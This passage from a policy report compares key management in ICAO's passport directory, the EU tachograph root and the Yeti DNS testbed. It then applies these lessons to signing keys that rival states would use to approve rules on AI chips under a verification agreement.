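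States can exchange certificates directly, but covering every pair of states would take thousands of exchanges, and more whenever a key changed. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, therefore set up its Public Key Directory in 2007. The directory had 110 participants in June 2026, most of them states (ICAO, 2026). In its slides, ICAO describes the system as a "sovereign" framework with "no single root".

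A state's top certificate enters ICAO's Public Key Directory (PKD) through a key import ceremony. The state keeps the private key at home, so the ceremony only has to establish that the public key is authentic. According to ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026), a representative of the state delivered the certificate to Montreal in person in 13 of the 24 ceremonies held in 2025. ICAO trusts the certificates on its own list because it received them through diplomatic channels.

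ICAO has to be sure that the envoy speaks for the state, since an impostor could otherwise register a key and use it to forge that state's passports. This is a diplomatic task, and foreign ministries already know how to accredit people. ICAO and the state also need to know that the imported file is the one the state created. They can compare its hash with one that the state supplies separately, much as Verisign's representative does at a root ceremony. A signed record of the hash would let the state prove later which key it had deposited.

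Only six participants joined in 2025, so most of that year's ceremonies were probably for existing members with new keys. A state can also create a "link certificate" by signing its new top key with the old one, as in a DNS root rollover.

ICAO publishes the certificates as a Master List, which had 597 entries on 24 September 2026. ICAO signs the list with a key certified by the United Nations, which has its own top key, as states do. A border agency that accepted every entry because ICAO had signed the list would in effect be relying on a single root again. Anyone who took over ICAO's list-signing key could add a false certificate for Brazil, and that agency would accept forged Brazilian passports.

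ICAO tells states to decide for themselves which certificates to trust. ICAO's *What is a Master List?* explains that a state can collect certificates from other states, authenticate them, and sign and publish its own list. A false entry in ICAO's list would then stand out, but only if someone compared that list with those that other states had compiled independently.

### Who can shut a state out of the directory?

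Members of the directory accept a memorandum of understanding. The Latvian Cabinet of Ministers' *Par Saprašanās memorandu par līdzdalību elektronisko mašīnlasāmo ceļošanas dokumentu ICAO Publiskās atslēgas* (2010) reproduces the November 2008 version, which was replaced in 2016. Under that version, members had to give at least a full year's notice before leaving. A member that did not pay its fees lost the service three months after the due date and got it back only after settling the debt. The 2008 text had no procedure for expelling a member over its conduct.

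Members could have added one by amendment, which needed the support of two-thirds of the paid-up members and the approval of ICAO's Council, its governing body of 36 states. The Council could also hear disputes between members, but could only recommend a solution.

Expulsion would do limited damage anyway, because the expelled state could keep signing passports and other states could get its certificate from its embassy. In practice, each state decides only for itself whether to exclude another, which it can do by deleting that state's certificate from its own border computers without asking anyone.

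The directory has survived a war between two of its members. At the end of 2025, nearly four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, ICAO still listed both countries as participants, along with the United States, China, Iran and Belarus, which it records as joining in 2019. The conflict did affect ICAO in other ways, and Russia failed to win re-election to its Council in October 2022. Membership does not show that any two of these states accept each other's certificates, but none of them had left the directory or been forced out.

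This is encouraging, but the directory requires little of rivals. A state that checks a passport's signature does not have to admit the traveller, and a government that wants to keep Russians out still benefits from knowing which Russian passports are real. The state that issued the passport also wants the check to succeed, whereas a state in an arms control agreement may want the check on its data to fail, because the data could be evidence against it.

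The host state also has less power here than at the DNS root. The new directory system, which ICAO launched in March 2026, has sites in Montreal, Singapore and Amsterdam. Canada could interrupt ceremonies and updates by closing ICAO's offices, but every state would still have its own private key and the certificates it had downloaded.

### Tachographs and the European root

A tachograph records when a lorry moves and who is driving, so that inspectors can enforce limits on working hours. Drivers and their employers therefore have a reason to tamper with it. According to the Joint Research Centre (2012), the European Commission's in-house science service, the main parts are a motion sensor, a recording unit in the vehicle, and cards for drivers, companies, workshops and inspectors.

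Appendix 11 of the EU's tachograph regulation sets up three levels of keys for first-generation tachographs. One European key pair is at the top, and its private key certifies the public keys of the member states. Each state's key then certifies the keys of equipment such as driver cards. A Polish tachograph can therefore check a Spanish driver's card by starting from the European public key. The root authority must keep a record of every national key it certifies, and it works under the authority and responsibility of the European Commission.

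National authorities create their own key pairs. Under the root policy published by the Joint Research Centre, they then submit a key certification request, and the root authority returns a certificate for the public key. National authorities also need European approval for their own policies. When Bulgaria updated the names and contact details in its policy in June 2023, the Bulgarian Member State Authority's *Certificate Policy and Symmetric Key Infrastructure Policy* (2023) recorded approval by the "European Authority".

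A national authority separately requests the secret key that protects the motion sensor. Without it, someone could replace the sensor with a device that falsely signalled that a moving lorry was parked. The root authority makes two random components and combines them by exclusive-or, as banks do, to form a master key. National authorities pass one component to the makers of recorders and put the other on workshop cards. When a mechanic inserts a card to pair a new sensor with a recorder, the recorder has both components and can rebuild the master key.

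Someone who breaks into a recorder or steals a workshop card therefore gets only one component. But each national authority receives both components, so any authority could leak the whole key, and no one could tell from the key which one had leaked it. A dishonest authority could also misuse its own signing key, for example by issuing a second card to a driver. The driver could then work twice the legal hours and show inspectors only half of them.

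The system extends beyond the EU through the AETR, a UN treaty on the working hours of international lorry and bus crews, whose parties include Russia and Belarus. The root authority's policy was already under discussion within the treaty by 2006, when a paper from the UN's economic commission for Europe set out security issues still to be solved (UNECE, 2006). Non-EU countries that use the system depend on a root that the European Commission controls, so the Commission could exclude one of them by refusing its next request.

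Such a refusal would take effect slowly, because the country could keep issuing cards under the national key that the root had already certified until that key expired. The Commission could not take back the motion sensor key. To protect its own lorries from a hostile former partner, it would need a new master key, and then new keys in sensors, recorders and workshop cards across Europe.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine should have tested the tachograph root arrangement. In April 2022 the EU banned Russian and Belarusian hauliers from carrying goods by road on its territory, with some exceptions. There appears to be no official statement on whether the root authority also stopped certifying keys for the two countries or supplying them with secret keys. This gap in the public record is serious because the tachograph root is the closest of these arrangements to a single key that rival governments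 depend on.

### The Yeti experiment

Three groups coordinated the Yeti project, which began in May 2015: the Beijing Internet Institute, Japan's WIDE Project and TISF, a US-based security project led by the engineer Paul Vixie. *Yeti DNS Testbed* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes 25 servers in 15 countries, including Russia and India. The servers provided the same list of top-level domains as the real DNS root, but with Yeti's own keys and server names. Only resolvers whose owners had chosen to take part used these servers, so mistakes could not harm the wider internet.

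In Yeti's original design, all three organisations held copies of the same two private keys, one for signing the key set and one for signing the list. Each organisation could fetch the real root and sign its own version without waiting for the others. But each could also leak the keys or sign a false list, and the signature would not have shown which one was responsible.

The coordinators then gave each organisation its own zone signing key. A central server combined the three public keys into one set and signed it with Yeti's KSK, which the organisations no longer shared. Each organisation signed its copy of the list with its own key. Resolvers could receive some answers signed in Beijing and others signed in Japan, and accepted them all because the KSK's signature covered all three keys.

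The coordinators tried this arrangement in a laboratory and then on the live testbed, where they monitored at least 45 resolvers for errors. After two years, Song and colleagues judged it workable and reliable, even when the three organisations replaced their keys on different schedules.

The extra keys made responses to queries for the key set larger, and more of those responses failed to arrive. The team measured this by sending queries from RIPE Atlas devices while Yeti was replacing its key signing key (KSK).

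| Keys in the answer | Size (bytes) | Queries that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Two ZSKs and one KSK | 1,139 | 0.4% |
| Three ZSKs and one KSK | 1,414 | 2.5% |
| Three ZSKs and two KSKs | 1,975 | 6.9% |

The 2007 proposal for several root signers would have produced even larger answers with three operators, so it might have done worse. A failed query does not necessarily cut off a user, because the resolver can retry by another route. Yeti's mailing list received no serious complaints from users during normal operation.

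Other faults came from having three slightly different copies of one list. Servers normally download only the changes since their last update. At Yeti, a server that applied one organisation's changes to another's copy could have ended up with an inconsistent list, so every server had to download the whole list each time. Updates often arrived more than 20 minutes late, partly because a server that was notified of a new version by one organisation would request it from another that did not have it yet.

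Yeti also replaced its KSK three times. In the first replacement, the coordinators deliberately ignored the 30 days that resolvers wait before trusting a new key. Some resolvers stopped working until their owners installed the new key by hand. In the second replacement, one resolver failed because its owner had not set up automatic key updates for every group of users it served.

All the coordinators had to approve changes to the testbed. One organisation, usually the Beijing institute, then entered the change in a shared file with a start time about two days ahead. The other two could check or correct it before it took effect automatically. Song and colleagues warned that a hacker who broke into one organisation's copy of the file might be able to introduce a bad server or a bad key for a time.

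Like the 2007 proposal, this design did not stop a dishonest signer, and any of the three organisations could have signed a false entry for .ru or .com. The coordinators proposed a further version that would keep the real root's signatures on most of the data, so anyone could check that nobody had altered the names. They had not built it by October 2018, when Song and colleagues published their account. That account ends too early to show whether the partnership could have survived after relations between China and the United States worsened.

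### One shared key or several?

| | Passport directory | Tachograph root | Yeti, later design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the private keys? | Each state holds its own | The European authority holds the root key; each state holds its national key | A central server holds the KSK; each organisation holds its own ZSK |
| Do members share a secret key? | No | Yes, for motion sensors | No |
| What could one dishonest member forge? | Its own passports | Its own cards, and sensor data anywhere | Any entry in the list |
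| Who can exclude a member? | Each state, at its own borders | The European authority, for everyone | Whoever controls the KSK, for everyone |
| What happened when relations worsened? | Russia and Ukraine both stayed | No official record for Russia or Belarus | Unknown after 2018 |

When each party has its own key, the power of each key depends on the rule that checking software uses to decide which signatures count. Each state vouches only for its own passports, so border software should reject a German passport signed under France's key. Yeti's resolvers accepted any of the three keys for everything. This kept the system running if one organisation failed, but it also meant that a single dishonest organisation could get false data accepted.

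None of these systems requires several parties to sign the same statement, though rivals would probably want that rule for a joint decision. A device could hold three public keys, one for each rival state and one for a neutral body, and accept a new instruction only if it was signed with at least two of the matching private keys. Because the device enforces this 2-of-3 quorum by counting signatures, the parties don't need a common vault or shares of a common key.

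Separate signatures also show whose keys were used for each approval, although a state could still claim that someone had stolen its key. When a key is rebuilt from shares, the signature looks the same whichever keyholders took part, so a party could deny its role in an improper signing. With separate keys, each party can also choose its own hardware and guard its key on its own territory, where its rivals can't seize it.

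The drawback is that checking becomes more complicated. Every device has to store several public keys and apply the rule correctly, and each party has to satisfy itself that the software does so. The size of the signatures need not be an obstacle. Three ECDSA signatures together are smaller than one of the DNS root's current RSA signatures. Even three quantum-resistant ML-DSA-44 signatures, which total about 7 kilobytes, would matter little to a device that receives new instructions a few times a year.

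The parties would still have to agree on how to replace a key. If two of the three can approve a replacement for the third party's key, they can recover from a loss like the one that spoiled the cryptologists' election, but they can also expel the third party by replacing its key with one of their own. If a replacement needs the consent of the party whose key it is, nobody can be expelled this way, but a party that has lost its key cannot prove its consent with a signature. It would have to send an envoy, as states do when they bring a new passport certificate to Montreal, and the parties would have to agree beforehand on what the envoy must bring.

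## Which findings apply to keys that verify an AI agreement?

The working methods of key ceremonies would suit an AI agreement with few changes, but the DNS root's division of power would not suit one, because it depends on an operator that everyone can accept. Two rival states might never agree on such an operator. Giving each of them its own key looks safer than keeping a shared key in a common vault.

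### What the keys would do

Companies train and run advanced AI on specialised chips in large data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". This processor monitors the data entering and leaving the chip and signs statements about it, for example that a company trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation. It signs them with a private key, which does the same job as the key in one of Sandia's seals.

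The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as a ban on very large training runs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that "approvers", probably major states or groups of states, decide which rules it accepts. The factory would store each approver's public key in the processor during assembly, and the processor would accept a new rule only if every approver had signed it.

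*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a more general check in which the processor accepts new software once enough different approvers have signed it. Adjusting a number within an agreed range might require fewer signatures than replacing the whole system.

Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, and a chip without a newer set would lock. Owners could not ignore a stricter rule for long, but the approvers would have to sign something about four times a year, as the DNS root's operator does.

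A licence key could control whether a chip runs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares three ways to control licences. If the inspected state controls them, it can leave the agreement and keep using its chips. If a rival controls them, the inspected state has much to lose by leaving, but the rival can switch off the chips for political reasons. If several parties must all consent, each has a veto, and destroying any one party's key prevents all further licences.

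*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system that doesn't need a chip trusted by both rival states. Monitors on a data centre's network cables send signed hashes of the traffic to the rival state, which can later demand a check of the data behind a random sample. Three computers inside the data centre, one trusted by each of the two states and one by a third party, examine that data and release a result only if they agree.

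| Key | What it does | Who approves its use | Provision for custody over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip's own key | Signs reports on the chip's work | The chip's owner, who chooses what to report | The enclosure erases the key if someone breaks in |
| Approvers' keys | Sign new rules | Every approver, or an agreed number | An update can change the list of approvers |
| Licence key | Lets chips keep running | The inspected state, its rival, or several parties | A footnote mentions key ceremonies |
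| Encryption keys | Lock a finished model until inspectors have checked it | Both states, which supply one key each | The model's owner can destroy its key afterwards |
| Network monitors' keys | Sign hashes of traffic | Nobody, because the monitors sign everything | None |
| Keys for inspection software | Approve the programs that examine the data | Both states | None |

The last column gives little detail. These proposals do not specify how many officers should guard an approving state's key, where to keep the backups, or what to do when the HSM wears out. Harack and colleagues cite the DNS root's ceremony as one way to manage keys at a jointly controlled site, but do not develop the idea. Cankaya treats secure setup as out of scope and lists installing the monitors as an open question.

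### What carries over

Government staff are as likely as anyone else to mistype a command, so scripts would be just as useful in ceremonies for verification keys. The accidents at certificate authorities show that people also need to check a script's content before the ceremony. Each state could review the proposed rule and compute its hash at home, then send a delegation to read the hash aloud, as Verisign's representative does at the DNS root key ceremonies.

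Independent witnesses might work even better between rivals than at the root key ceremonies, because a rival's delegation would look for faults, while the root's volunteers have little reason to suspect the staff.

These witnesses could also have better equipment than those at a root ceremony, where nobody can see what passes between the laptop and the HSM. Cankaya suggests passive splitters for a similar problem. A splitter divides the light in an optical fibre so that each side receives an exact copy of whatever a device sends. The simplest kind is fused glass, which both sides can inspect under a microscope. If the signing machine's only output ran through a splitter, every delegation would receive each signature the machine made, including any not in the script.

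Spare sites protect against fires and stuck safes no matter who owns the key, provided that the officers' credentials work at both sites. But extra copies of the key make it harder to show that nobody has misused it. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves that a state approved an update, but proving that it did not approve one would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key, so a state with four HSMs would need trustworthy records from all four.

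Planned key replacement could be easier than at the root, whose operator cannot identify most of the machines that rely on its key. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to keep a register of relevant chips and data centres, and the chips would need new software every few months anyway. A routine update could add the new public key alongside the old one, and the new key would stay unused until the inspectors had confirmed that the registered chips had it. The agreement should set the date of the switch, since nobody could make the root's operator keep to its own timetable.

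### What does not carry over

#### Reliance on one operator

The root operator's power to override its keyholders in an emergency would be dangerous in an AI agreement, because the state that hosts the operator might want to cheat and could pressure the operator into declaring an emergency.

Rivals would still need a way to break a deadlock, because their chips would lock if they could not agree on the next set of rules. Aarne and Petrie propose that every approver must sign a change to the rules, but that a smaller number can extend the current ones. This emergency power is much safer than the root operator's, because it can only extend rules that everyone has already accepted.

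After all the approvers sign a stricter rule, one of them could still secretly sign an extension of the old rule for its own data centres. Chips there would accept the extension because they could not tell that a newer rule existed. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but it also makes it easier for a few approvers to extract concessions by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting updates, though they leave the details to further research. A public log like the web's Certificate Transparency might also help if chips rejected any extension without proof that it had been logged.

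#### Publishing everything

An AI agreement would have more secrets to protect than the DNS root, whose operator can publish almost everything about its ceremonies. In the scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, the inspecting state hides its tests from the inspected state, which hides its models and data from the inspectors. Harack and colleagues also consider concealing the location of licensing systems to protect them from attack. Even a ceremony's script could be sensitive, because one written for an urgent repair might reveal a flaw in the chips before their owners had fixed it.

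The delegations could see the full record while the public saw only its hash. Publishing the hash on the day of the ceremony would make any later change to the record detectable, and the parties could release the record once it was harmless. Until then, countries without a delegation in the room would have to trust the countries that took part.

#### A public that can refuse a bad key

People who run DNS resolvers can, in principle, reject a key they distrust. The owner of an AI chip cannot have the same freedom, because the owner is the party the rules restrict and could escape them by rejecting the approvers' keys.

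The chip's design may rule out refusal. If the manufacturer builds the trust anchors permanently into the circuitry, nobody can replace them, even if every approver wants to. Letting an approved update rewrite the anchors avoids this problem but brings back the risk that some approvers will expel another.

The most important check therefore has to happen at the factory. If someone swapped an approver's public key for their own during assembly, the chip would treat that person as the approver. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing a representative of each major bloc at every production site and having someone other than the manufacturer test the processors. Inspectors would also closely examine perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If a factory altered 1,000 devices, the chance of examining at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, but if it altered only ten, the chance would be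 about 1%.

Having every chip display its stored public keys would take little effort and catch honest mistakes, but it would not reliably catch sabotage, because an altered chip could display the right keys and use others.

### Seven cards and one vault

Suppose two rival states, A and B, share one key for approving rules. A neutral body keeps the key in an HSM in its vault, and seven cards can activate the HSM. Each state holds three cards and the neutral body holds one.

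| Cards needed to sign | Cards that may be missing | Can one state block a signature? | How many of A's cards would B need if the neutral body helped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | No | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | Yes | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | Yes, and so can the neutral body | 3 |

With a threshold of four, the neutral body and one state can impose a rule on the other state. Neither state is likely to accept this unless it is very confident that the neutral body will stay neutral.

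A threshold of five fixes this, because one state and the neutral body hold only four cards between them. Both states must take part, and the system still works if any two cards are missing. However, either state can block every signature by withholding its three cards.

This rule protects a state less than it appears to, because B needs only one of A's three cards if it has won over the neutral body. If each of A's officers has an independent 5% chance of yielding to bribery or blackmail, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. More cards make it easier for a state's officers to attend, but also give its rival more people to recruit.

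Requiring two cards from each state and giving the neutral body none would be safer. B would then have to win over two of A's three officers, which has about a 0.7% chance of happening on the same assumption. Each state could still lose one card without losing the ability to sign. The parties could split the secret that activates the HSM into two components by exclusive-or, as banks do, and give one to each state. Each state would then use Shamir's method to divide its component among three officers, any two of whom could rebuild it. The neutral body would still run the vault and witness the signing, but corrupting it would not give either state another card.

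### Two national keys

The states could instead keep separate keys at home, as they do for passports, and have every chip require both signatures before accepting a new rule.

This gives each state the same veto as a threshold of five, without a common vault or HSM. It fits the current proposals well. Aarne and Petrie already give each approver its own key, and Cankaya describes a small trusted computer that could check for both states' signatures before it uses a program.

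A big advantage of national keys is that the states don't have to share an HSM. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and according to Cankaya, they failed with anything but extremely simple chips. With national keys, neither state has to trust the other's HSM, because a faulty one endangers only its owner's key. Both must still trust the processor that checks the signatures inside the AI chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own processor and the device could lock if their outputs differed.

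Each state would carry out most of the ceremony on its own. The states would need to meet only to exchange public keys, confirm that the factory had installed them, and replace them.

#### If the host seizes the vault

Suppose the shared vault is in state A, signing requires five of the officers' seven cards, and A sends in the police. If the cards stay in the building, as they do at the DNS root, A gets all seven and can sign whatever it likes unless the cards are protected by secret PINs. State B's officers should therefore take their cards home.

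A would then have its own three cards and perhaps the neutral body's, one fewer than it needs. But B's officers have to bring their cards to every ceremony, so A could wait for a ceremony and seize the vault then. A vault in a neutral country would reduce this danger, though the host country would have the same opportunity.

Even if A cannot use the key, it can keep everyone else from using it. A spare HSM in another country would not help, because B and the neutral body have only four cards, too few to use the key. No new rules could be issued, and the chips would lock when the current rules expired. That would hurt both states equally unless A had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that had done this could gain by blocking every update and letting its rival's chips shut down.

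If each country holds its own key, there is no common vault to seize. A could still withhold its own signature, but to impose a rule it would have to steal B's key from B's territory. The stolen key would be very valuable to A, which could then sign for both countries. However, B could protect its key with as many guards, officers and backups as it liked, without asking A.

#### If a supplier leaves the business

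Switching to another maker's HSMs was slow even at the DNS root, where everyone involved wanted the move to succeed. Rivals sharing a key would have to agree on a new supplier, and each might suspect the other of favouring a maker it could influence. If the key could not leave the old HSMs, the rivals would also need to put a new public key in every chip. If the manufacturer had fixed the old public key in the circuitry, it could not be replaced, and the rivals would have to keep the old HSMs working for as long as the chips were in use.

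New chips could carry the new key while the old hardware security modules (HSMs) served the old chips. The old HSMs might not be needed for very long. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for the most advanced development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch, although the old chips might still be useful for other work.

With national keys, only the state that had bought from the departing supplier would need new machines. But if both states must sign every update, its rival would have to approve its new public key and could demand something in return. Each state could avoid this by registering two public keys at the start and keeping the matching private keys in HSMs from different makers. Chips could then accept a signature from either key, though a thief would also have two keys to target.

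#### If a state withdraws

If state A leaves and takes its three cards, no one can approve another rule under a threshold of five. A threshold of four would let B and the neutral body continue, but it would also let them write the rules for A's chips. A might refuse to join on those terms.

Two national keys lead to the same deadlock, because state A can stop signing. The power to extend existing rules could help, but it is awkward with two approvers because a majority would require both signatures. If one signature were enough for an extension, either state could secretly keep its chips on old rules.

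A neutral body could help by holding a key that counted only towards extending the current rules. Any two of the three parties could then extend them. If A left, B and the neutral body could keep the chips running, but could not change the rules without A. To extend an old rule secretly, a state would need the neutral body's help.

No arrangement of keys can stop a state from leaving an AI agreement. Harack and colleagues assume that the state hosting a site can always take it by force. They suggest that each state could place some of its AI chips in neutral countries, so that it would lose them if it left.

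### Where a shared key would still be useful

An agreement between major powers would probably need the cooperation of smaller states, which might see little reason to follow rules that others wrote. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a bloc of such states act as one approver.

The bloc could give each member its own key, but every chip would then have to store all the keys and apply the bloc's voting rule. Whenever a member joined or left, every chip would need an update that the major powers had also signed. With a single shared key, the bloc could reorganise its keyholders without updating the chips.

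Such a bloc would resemble the DNS root's keyholders more than two rivals would, because its members would come from many countries and share an interest in keeping the key safe. It would still need real joint control, since the country that hosted the vault might want to use the key alone. The damage from that would be limited, because changing a rule would also require the major powers' signatures.
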